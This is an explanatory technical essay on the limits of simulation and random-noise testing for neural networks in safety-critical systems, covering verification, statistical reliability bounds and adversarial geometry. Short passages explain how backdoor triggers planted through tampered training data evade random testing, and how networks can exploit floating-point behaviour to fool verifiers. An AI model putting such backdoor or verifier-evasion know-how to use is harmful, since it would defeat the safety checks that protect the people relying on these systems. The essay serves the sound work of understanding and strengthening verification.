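# Why simulation and random-noise testing cannot give formal guarantees for deep neural networks

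## What a passed test shows and what a formal guarantee claims

Testing and formal verification both check whether a deep neural network behaves as its developers intend. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Manufacturers put these networks into cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone, so they must show that their products are safe. Much of their evidence comes from simulation tests, which run the system against a computer model of its surroundings, sensors or body, and from random-noise tests, which add random perturbations to an input and check the output. These tests check only the inputs that someone ran, whereas a formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated requirement holds for every input in a stated set.

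*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop held in February 2025, makes the same distinction. It says that testing and simulation are widely used but "provide no formal guarantees". Formal verification does provide them, but it scales badly and often cannot handle requirements that have no mathematical form.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A network passes its input through a series of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example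 in which the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 in three units, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The next layer takes these outputs as its input, and so on through the last layer. The whole network is therefore a single function, f(x) = φ_K(…φ_3(φ_2(x))), where each φ is one layer.

A much-used example of what people want to prove about such a function comes from aircraft collision avoidance. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other traffic. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that the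 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

A requirement of this kind is called a property, or specification. It states precisely what the network must do for every input in a given set. The precondition defines which inputs are in the set, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the outputs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses these terms, as do other sources. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which takes one image with a known correct label and requires the network to assign that label to every image within a small distance ε of it.

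Formal verification means computing either a proof that a property holds or a counterexample, which is an allowed input for which the property fails. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that one search serves both purposes. The verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

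In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use the standard definitions, under which a verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property. A verifier that answers "unknown" on hard cases can still be sound. They point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound. A manufacturer who treats a passed test campaign as a proof is using such a program, which passes every network that has the property and also some that do not.

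Engineers also distinguish a malfunction from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. In a neural network, the fault is often a combination of weights, with no single faulty line of code to find, and it can stay dormant on every input the testers try.

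### No failure in N draws, no failure for any input

The input distribution describes how likely each input is, either in testing or in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls the distribution in use the "operational profile", a term from software engineering. The violation probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the property.

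If a tester draws N inputs and sees no failure, the test shows that the property holds at those N points. A formal guarantee claims that the property holds at every input in the set. The test result does not imply the guarantee, because a network that fails only at other inputs would also have passed. To conclude anything about untested inputs, the tester needs a further assumption. If the test inputs were drawn independently and future inputs come from the same distribution, the tester can derive a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of a violation with a stated confidence. A verifier instead reasons from the network's weights and structure.

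The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the argument about ordinary machines and programs in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. His example was the multiplication instruction of his university's computer. It multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications, and at 2^14 a second the machine would have needed about 30,000 years to try them all. He argued that testing only a sample would miss whole classes of critical cases, and concluded that testing serves to show "the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

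The maxim has an exception, which the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses. If the set of inputs is finite, testing all of them proves the program correct on that set. A network on a real computer has a finite number of possible inputs. A standard 32-bit number between 0 and 1 can take about a billion values, so a one-input network could be tested on every one. Five such inputs, as many as an ACAS Xu network has, give about 10^45 combinations, which is too many to test. Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judge insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour.

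Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, question the focus on whether any violation exists. They object that a counterexample alone does not show how often the network fails, and that most applications tolerate some risk, so they would rather estimate the probability of a violation. That is a reasonable aim, and it may be the only realistic one for a vision system that nobody can make perfect, but the resulting claim is weaker than a formal guarantee and depends on the chosen input distribution.

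### A spike made of three units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far apart the two claims can be. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, let h = 0.000001, and let a be some number between 0 and 1 − 2h. Three ReLU units are enough to build the function

f(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − h) + ReLU(x − a − 2h)] / h.

Below a, all three terms are zero. Between a and a + h, only the first term is positive, and f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. From there to a + 2h, the second term falls twice as fast as the first rises, so f drops back to 0 in a straight line. Beyond a + 2h, the three terms cancel, so f stays at 0. This shape is called a hat function, and He, Li and colleagues (2018) give the same three-unit formula for it in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*.

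The property "f(x) is at most 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1" fails between a + h/2 and a + 3h/2, an interval of length h, or one millionth of the input range.

Someone who can see the weights can find the spike at once. The function has four straight pieces, and each is highest at one of its ends, so it is enough to compute f at 0, a, a + h, a + 2h and 1. The values are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so a + h is a counterexample. If the spike were only 0.4 high, computing f at the same five points would prove the property for all the infinitely many inputs in between.

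Each uniformly random input has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the failure. Ten thousand draws will miss it with probability 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, and a million draws will still miss it more than a third of the time. The passed tests also give no warning, because f is exactly 0 everywhere outside the narrow spike.

If the property is loosened to "f(x) is below 1", it fails only at the point a + h. Under a uniform distribution over the real numbers, the probability of drawing that point is zero. Webb and colleagues treat a violation probability of exactly zero as the counterpart of a verified network, but here the probability is zero and the property is still false. One isolated point will rarely matter in engineering, but a formal guarantee must hold for every input.

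A network can have a slope of a million even if no single layer does, because slopes multiply from layer to layer. Six layers that each magnify a change tenfold magnify it a millionfold together. With several inputs, a failing region can be tiny even without steep slopes. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six inputs fills one millionth of the input set.

He and colleagues state that every ReLU network is continuous and divides its input space into flat-sided regions, on each of which it is linear. In principle, then, larger networks can also be checked piece by piece. But the number of cases can double with every added unit, and networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge for verifiers, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

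### How testers run the two kinds of test

A random-noise test of an image classifier starts with an image that the network labels correctly. The tester randomly generates a perturbation, for instance a small independent change to every pixel, with no change larger than ε, then adds it to the image and runs the network once. The tester then applies a formula to the output. Webb and colleagues' formula subtracts the original label's score from the highest score among the other labels, and a result of zero or more counts as a violation. The tester repeats this many times and reports the fraction of violations. No person has to look at the noisy images, because the tester assumes that such small changes don't alter the correct label.

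A simulation test uses a driving situation instead. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels at which vehicle engineers describe one: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario gives ranges for the speeds and distances, and a concrete one fixes every value, chosen by the tester or a program. The simulator then computes what the vehicle's sensors would register, the network and the rest of the driving software respond, the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly, and the cycle repeats. To decide whether the vehicle passed, a program called a monitor usually checks the record of the run against a rule such as "no collision", though an engineer may also review the run.

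A 30-second run at 20 camera images a second feeds the network 600 images, but they are not 600 independent tests, because each image depends on what the vehicle did a moment earlier and all of them come from one sampled situation. The result also applies to the whole vehicle, which can pass even if the network mislabels a pedestrian in several images, as long as the braking system reacts in time.

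### Faults that these tests tend to miss

The spike is a failure in a very small region. A related failure lies in one particular direction from a normal input. Random noise changes thousands of pixels independently, so much of its effect cancels out. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to cause an error, so the effects of its parts can add up. Huang and colleagues note that such changes are sometimes invisible to people.

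Other failures are deliberately planted. An attacker who tampers with the training data or the network can install a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, appears in its input. If the patch consists of 16 grey pixels with 256 possible shades each, uniformly random pixels will reproduce it exactly about once in 10^38 attempts. A real trigger tolerates some deviation, but hardly enough to make random discovery likely.

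Some failures occur only when a fault coincides with a particular situation. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one to do harm. If a camera drops a few images, this may not matter on an empty road but may have grave consequences as a child steps off the kerb. If the fault and the situation each occur independently in one run out of a thousand, they occur together in one out of a million. Testers therefore use fault injection, deliberately corrupting hardware state, software values or sensor data to see how the system reacts. They still have to inject the right fault at the right moment.

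Longer testing can expose a tiny failing region or a rare coincidence, but not a failure that the simulator cannot reproduce. If the simulated camera doesn't model glare from low sun on a wet road, a million more runs will not include it. The difference between a simulated run and the matching physical run is called the reality gap. Repeating tests also doesn't add situations that nobody put in the test set. Bensalem and colleagues stress that manufacturers use learned components precisely where the environment is open and changing, as in city traffic, which makes it hard to list every situation.

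The remaining class is differences between the tested model and the deployed program, which affect proofs as well as tests. Computers round numbers, so results can depend on the order and precision of the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tried gave wrong results for these networks because it analysed them as if their arithmetic were exact.

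Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, examined compilers, the programs that translate a trained network into fast code for a particular chip. They call a compilation decision equivalent if the original and compiled networks give the same label for every input, and "observable" decision equivalent if the labels match on a finite sample. Three image classifiers, with three compilers and two kinds of hardware, passed the sample test on all 100 randomly chosen inputs. The researchers then ran a deliberate search on 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, starting from inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal. In 31 of those models, they found patterns that changed the prediction after compilation, though nobody had planted them.

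## Statistical theory: how much a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose a tester draws inputs independently from some distribution, and the network violates a property on each input with probability p. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N tests pass with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very close to e^(−pN), so the result depends almost entirely on pN, the average number of failures in N tests. In the three-ReLU example, p is one in a million, so 100,000 tests give pN = 0.1. All of them pass with probability 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905, so the tester misses the failure about 90% of the time.

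A tester doesn't know the violation probability p and has to bound it from the test results. The usual method is to find the value of p at which N independent tests would have only a 5% chance of all passing. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which for large N is very close to ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. If all N tests pass, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The numerator rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and to 6.9 for 99.9%. If one of the N tests fails, the 95% bound becomes 4.7/N.

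After 100,000 clean tests of the three-ReLU network, the tester can therefore put the violation probability below 0.00003. This bound is correct, since the true probability is thirty times smaller, but the network still violates the property on some inputs. More clean tests would lower the bound, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" in classical statistics means only that, if the failure rate were above the bound, a run without failure would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would require an assumption, made before testing, about which rates are likely. If twenty manufacturers each tested a network whose failure rate equalled the bound, on average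 one would pass.

### One failure per billion hours

The rule also works for operating time if p is the probability of failure in an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, a figure that excluded software faults. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

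Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10^10 hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear on one copy of the system, and 114 years on 10,000 copies. For a computer that handles ten inputs a second, the same target allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10^−15 per input.

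They also examined several ways around this problem, including testing faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. But flight control computers handle ten or more inputs a second, and someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

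Random-noise tests of a neural network can be run in very large numbers, because each takes little compute and a program can check the result. At 10,000 images a second, three billion tests take three and a half days. If none fails, the resulting bound of one in a billion on the failure probability applies only to that noise around those starting images, so it does not give a failure rate per hour on the road.

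Another approach, called reliability growth modelling, is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

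How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, no feasible test can show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence predicts joint failures at around 10^−10 per hour, but if the true rate were 10^−7, a century of testing would most likely reveal none. Neural networks that vote may also fail together more often than independence predicts, particularly if they learned from the same data.

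Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability distribution to the unknown failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. They showed that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance that a program lasts another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

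A prior opinion helps only if it is very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must practically believe before testing starts that the system will run that long without failure. A good record of earlier projects adds limited confidence. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini did not regard proof as a complete answer either, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that description may be wrong.

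### 275 million miles

The best-known application to vehicles is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It treats each mile as one test, with probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of passing without a death. The number of miles without a death needed for confidence C is then n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), which is the equation for (1 − p)^N solved for N. At 95% confidence, n is 2.996/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

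The 275 million miles without a death are a minimum, and they show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, since pN would be 1.5. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which the fleet would cause about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. More frequent events can be tested in far fewer miles. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the rule gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

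### Assumptions behind the bound

All these figures assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use, that someone judges every failure correctly, and that the system does not change.

Camera images from one simulated run are not independent tests, and counting them as if they were distorts the bound. If 167 runs of 600 images each pass, counting all 100,200 images gives a bound of 0.003% per image, while counting runs gives 3/167, or 1.8% per run. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, adds an unknown probability that one failure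 directly follows another.

The input distribution is harder to get right. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Engineers can record how often a car meets rain or roadworks, but they will have little data on rare combinations. In a random-noise test, the tester invents the distribution. Few cameras disturb every pixel independently by a uniformly random amount, so a bound on failures under that noise does not directly give a bound on failures in use.

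The bound is weaker if the monitor that judges the tests misses some failures. If it misses a share m of them at random, the tester observes failures with probability p(1 − m), and the bound on p grows to 3/(N(1 − m)). A monitor that misses nine failures in ten therefore requires ten times as many tests for the same bound. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, perhaps because nobody wrote a rule against it, the tests give no bound on the probability of that kind.

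Even the correct answer can be hard to establish. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The paper's statistics assume that each case has been labelled correctly.

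### Software updates and changed inputs

A software update replaces the tested function with a different one, so earlier tests without failure no longer count unless someone can show that they still apply. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. If Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars received monthly updates, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would then support an upper bound of 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

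A small variation on the three-ReLU network shows why similar behaviour in two versions of a network is weak evidence that both satisfy a property. Suppose the spike is 0.4 high, so the network satisfies the property "f(x) is at most 0.5". An update then multiplies the output by 1.5, which raises the spike to 0.6 and violates the property. The two versions differ only inside the spike, so 100,000 random comparisons will most likely find no difference. Rerunning old tests adds little evidence if developers used those tests to find and repair faults, because the inputs are then no longer independent of the network.

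Developers may instead cite a trend of improvement. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements (occasions when a human took over) from 51 months of road tests by the robotaxi company Waymo. They estimated the median distance to the next disengagement at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims, because the latest change could break the trend and nobody would notice until the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that a repair can raise the failure rate by any amount.

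A shift in inputs affects the bound even if the software stays the same. If no group of inputs is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the violation probability in use is at most c times the probability in testing, so the bound grows from 3/N to 3c/N. For example, if the spike network's inputs in use come from an interval one thousandth as wide that still contains the spike, c is 1,000 and the violation probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. That is more than 30 times the tester's original bound of 0.00003, but the corrected bound of 0.03 still holds.

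No finite c exists for situations that the tests could not produce. If 1% of inputs in use are of this kind and the rest follow the test distribution, the best available bound is roughly 3/N + 0.01. Beyond a few thousand tests, the 0.01 makes up most of the bound, and further testing hardly lowers it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Manufacturers could object that these enormous numbers leave out what they know about their systems before testing. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends largely on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed, requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below ε". The analyst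 then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior fitting the statement would give.

Zhao and colleagues proved which prior is the worst. For a clean run and a claim that the rate is at most p, it places the favourable share of belief, θ, exactly at ε, and the rest just above p. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n), approximately.

Their example sets p to the human death rate and ε to a rate a hundred times lower. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% belief in the lower rate has odds of 9 to 1, so driving without a death only has to multiply those odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. For an assessor who starts with 10% belief, the odds must be multiplied by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

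The saving comes from the prior, because an assessor who wants to show that a car is as safe as a human driver starts out 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could rest on simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from autonomous vehicles. No mileage can support a claim below ε. For conventional software, an assessor may sometimes argue that the program is perfect, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real-world learning task, because failures are so easy to find.

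The method is more practical when the target is modest. For an inspection robot on an offshore rig, with ε at one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000 miles, the assessor with 90% prior belief needs fewer than 1,000 miles without failure. The 3/N rule requires about 3,000.

Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. When the log contained no failures, distinguishing the two types made no difference. After a single failure of known type, one of their assessors permanently lost all confidence in the monitor. That assessor had set a minimum only for the total failure rate, so a good monitor might almost never fail in that way, and the observed failure was overwhelming evidence that the monitor was not good. If the log records the failure but not its type, the same assessor can regain confidence after a finite number of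 clean results. Less detailed data therefore led to a more optimistic claim, even though the method was designed to be cautious.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to changed conditions. Its example is a car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on that basis the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. The benefit also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter ones raise the confidence from 0.844 to only 0.899.

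Their calculation assumes the vehicle does not change, and they leave software updates to future work. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use the failure history of an old system to assess its successor. A manufacturer can also expand operation in stages, using safe operation so far to justify a further limited period. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a version of this "confidence bootstrapping" by Peter Bishop and colleagues, who use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. Every variant gives a lower limit on an assessor's confidence for a stated pattern of use, and that limit applies only to assessors who accept the prior.

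### Sampling certificates

Other methods use no prior and certify a network directly from samples. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a software toolbox with two of them. The user defines a safe set of outputs, and the toolbox measures how far each sampled output lies inside or outside it.

Scenario optimisation takes the worst of these distances and moves the boundary of the set to that point. The set shrinks if every sampled output was safe and grows otherwise. For a permitted violation probability Δ, a confidence 1 − β and one adjustable number, N = (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + 1) samples are enough. The toolbox's other method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole sampled distribution. It needs N = ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, where ε is the permitted error.

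Conformal prediction uses a simpler argument about ranks. Suppose the limit is the largest of 999 test scores, such as the sizes of a network's errors. If the next score comes from the same source, so that all orderings of the 1,000 scores are equally likely, it exceeds the limit with probability at most 1 in 1,000. This condition on the orderings is somewhat weaker than independence.

The sample sizes differ widely because the methods give different certificates. The table uses a violation probability of 0.1% throughout, and a confidence of 99.9% for methods that include a confidence level.

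| Method | Draws | What the certificate states |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, (1 − p)^N | 6,905 | If the violation probability were above 0.1%, a clean run would have had less than a 0.1% chance. |
| Scenario optimisation | 12,510 | With 99.9% confidence, a new output falls within the adjusted set with probability at least 99.9%. |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, error 0.001 | 3,800,452 | With 99.9% confidence, the sampled share of outputs within any limit is within 0.001 of the true share. |
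| Conformal prediction | 999 | On average over all possible samples, a new score exceeds the limit with probability at most 0.1%. |

The conformal certificate holds only on average. With 999 scores, the chance of computing a limit that more than 0.1% of future scores exceed can be as high as 0.999^999, or 37%. Users who need assurance about the particular limit they computed must draw more samples.

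Each certificate applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Randomized smoothing uses samples to certify every input within some radius of a given input, but only with a stated confidence. Its certificate also covers a new classifier, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, rather than the original network.

An example from Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues shows how far such a certificate is from a formal guarantee. They gave a small ReLU network inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, and defined the safe set as a circle of radius 20,000. Both methods certified that outputs fall inside it with probability 99.9%. Scenario optimisation could only shrink the radius to about 16,200, because it has to include the largest sampled output, while the other method reduced it to about 770. But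 the inputs have no upper limit, and a ReLU network's outputs normally grow with its inputs, so some allowed inputs almost certainly give outputs outside all three circles.

### Failures rarer than the sample

Some methods try to estimate the probability of failures that don't appear in the sample. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use a program to generate realistic images of each class, then perturb each image at random and estimate how often its label changes. For many images, a change is too unlikely to appear in any reasonable number of draws. They therefore record the margin, which is the same score difference that Webb and colleagues use and is positive when the network fails.

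If the margins around an image follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds −μ/σ. When the mean is five standard deviations below zero, this probability is about 3 in 10 million. A thousand draws are enough to estimate μ and σ. The argument for a normal distribution is that a small perturbation changes the margin by a sum of many small, independent pixel effects, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

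That argument is strongest near the middle of the distribution, but the estimate depends on the far tail, where a thousand draws provide no data. Li and colleagues themselves question the accuracy of the fit when the probability is extremely small, and they correct it with multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare failure through a series of more common near-failures. They then certify, within a stated error and confidence, the share of images from their generating program whose failure probability is below a chosen threshold. The sampling error has a proven bound, but the normal fit is an assumption.

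The spike network violates that assumption. For the property "f(x) is at most 0.5", the margin is f(x) − 0.5. In about four out of five runs of 100,000 uniform draws, no input lands on the spike, so every margin equals −0.5. The fitted mean is then −0.5, and the fitted standard deviation and estimated failure probability are both zero. Splitting cannot correct the estimate in those runs, because no sampled input is closer to failure than the others.

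## Geometric theory: why random noise misses failures close by

The statistical bounds limit how often a network fails, but they do not depend on how close the failures are to ordinary inputs. A network can pass millions of random-noise tests around an image even though a change far smaller than the noise, in the right direction, would alter the label it assigns. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

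A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. The inputs whose total is exactly zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. Moving parallel to this surface does not change the total, so the shortest way to change the label is to move straight towards the boundary. An attacker who has the weights can calculate this direction, but random noise points that way only by chance. In most of the results below, the size of a change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

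### One direction among 3,072

Suppose noise of length r points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. One of its components moves the input towards or away from the boundary, and the other d − 1 are parallel to the boundary. The squares of all d components add up to r², and every direction is equally likely, so each square averages r²/d. The noise therefore moves the input towards or away from the boundary by only about r/√d.

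A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has d = 3,072 values, so √d = 55.4. Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise has a length close to σ√d, and its component towards the boundary also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the noise is typically five times as long as the distance D to the boundary, then σ = 5D/55.4 = 0.09D, and the boundary is 11.09 standard deviations away. The probability of crossing it is Φ(−11.09), or about 7 in 10^29, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

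At 10,000 tests a second, the first crossing would take about 4 × 10^16 years on average. In three dimensions, noise five times as long as D would cross the boundary in 36% of tests. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise must be about 24 times as long as D to cross it in even 1% of tests.

Testers often limit the change to each pixel to some ε, rather than limiting the length of the whole change. If all the weights have the same size, the worst such change moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Its effect on the total is √(3d) times the standard deviation of the effect of uniform random noise, or 96 times for d = 3,072. Even if a tenth of the worst change were enough to alter the label, the effect of random noise would have to reach 9.6 standard deviations to do the same.

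Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d relation for linear classifiers. They also give an example of a classifier that labels all its data correctly but is very fragile. The task is to distinguish images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the others. A linear classifier can ignore the lines and label every image correctly by its total brightness, but then each image is at a distance of √d × a from the boundary.

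That distance is 0.032 for a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with a = 0.001, on a scale where the line has a brightness of about 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 changes a typical pixel by about ten times a, but it changes the label in only about 0.07% of draws. Darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.001 changes the label every time.

### The theorem for curved boundaries

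A deep network's decision boundary can bend, so the linear result does not automatically apply to it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to boundaries that bend only gently. They also studied "semi-random" noise, which is partly random and partly adversarial. It is the smallest perturbation that changes the label using only m randomly chosen directions. With m = 1 the direction is entirely random, and with m = d the noise is fully adversarial.

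Let D be the distance from the input to the boundary, and D_m the length of the smallest perturbation within the m random directions. If the boundary is flat enough, then with high probability

0.875 √ζ₁ × √(d/m) × D ≤ D_m ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × D.

The numbers ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and the chosen probability, and both approach 1 as m grows. With ten labels and m = 250, D_m lies between 0.72 √(d/m) D and 1.84 √(d/m) D with probability at least 99.5%. For m = 1 the range is much wider, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

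The factor √(d/m) falls quickly as m grows. In 3,072 dimensions, a single random direction typically needs a perturbation about 55 times as long as D, but a search within the space spanned by 31 random directions, 1% of the total, needs only about 10 times D. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that networks highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations are also vulnerable to noise that is almost entirely random. Adding even a little search to a random test can therefore improve it greatly.

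The flatness condition limits the boundary's curvature, which is defined using balls that touch the boundary at a point and lie entirely on one side. At each point, the largest such ball on each side is found, and the smaller of the two counts. If q is the smallest radius this gives anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is κ = 1/q, which is zero for a flat boundary. For each label whose boundary is close enough to matter, the theorem requires κD ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d), where D is the distance to that boundary. In the example with m = 250 and d = 3,072, every ball must have a radius of at least 99 times D. For m = 1, the radius must be more than 15,000 times D.

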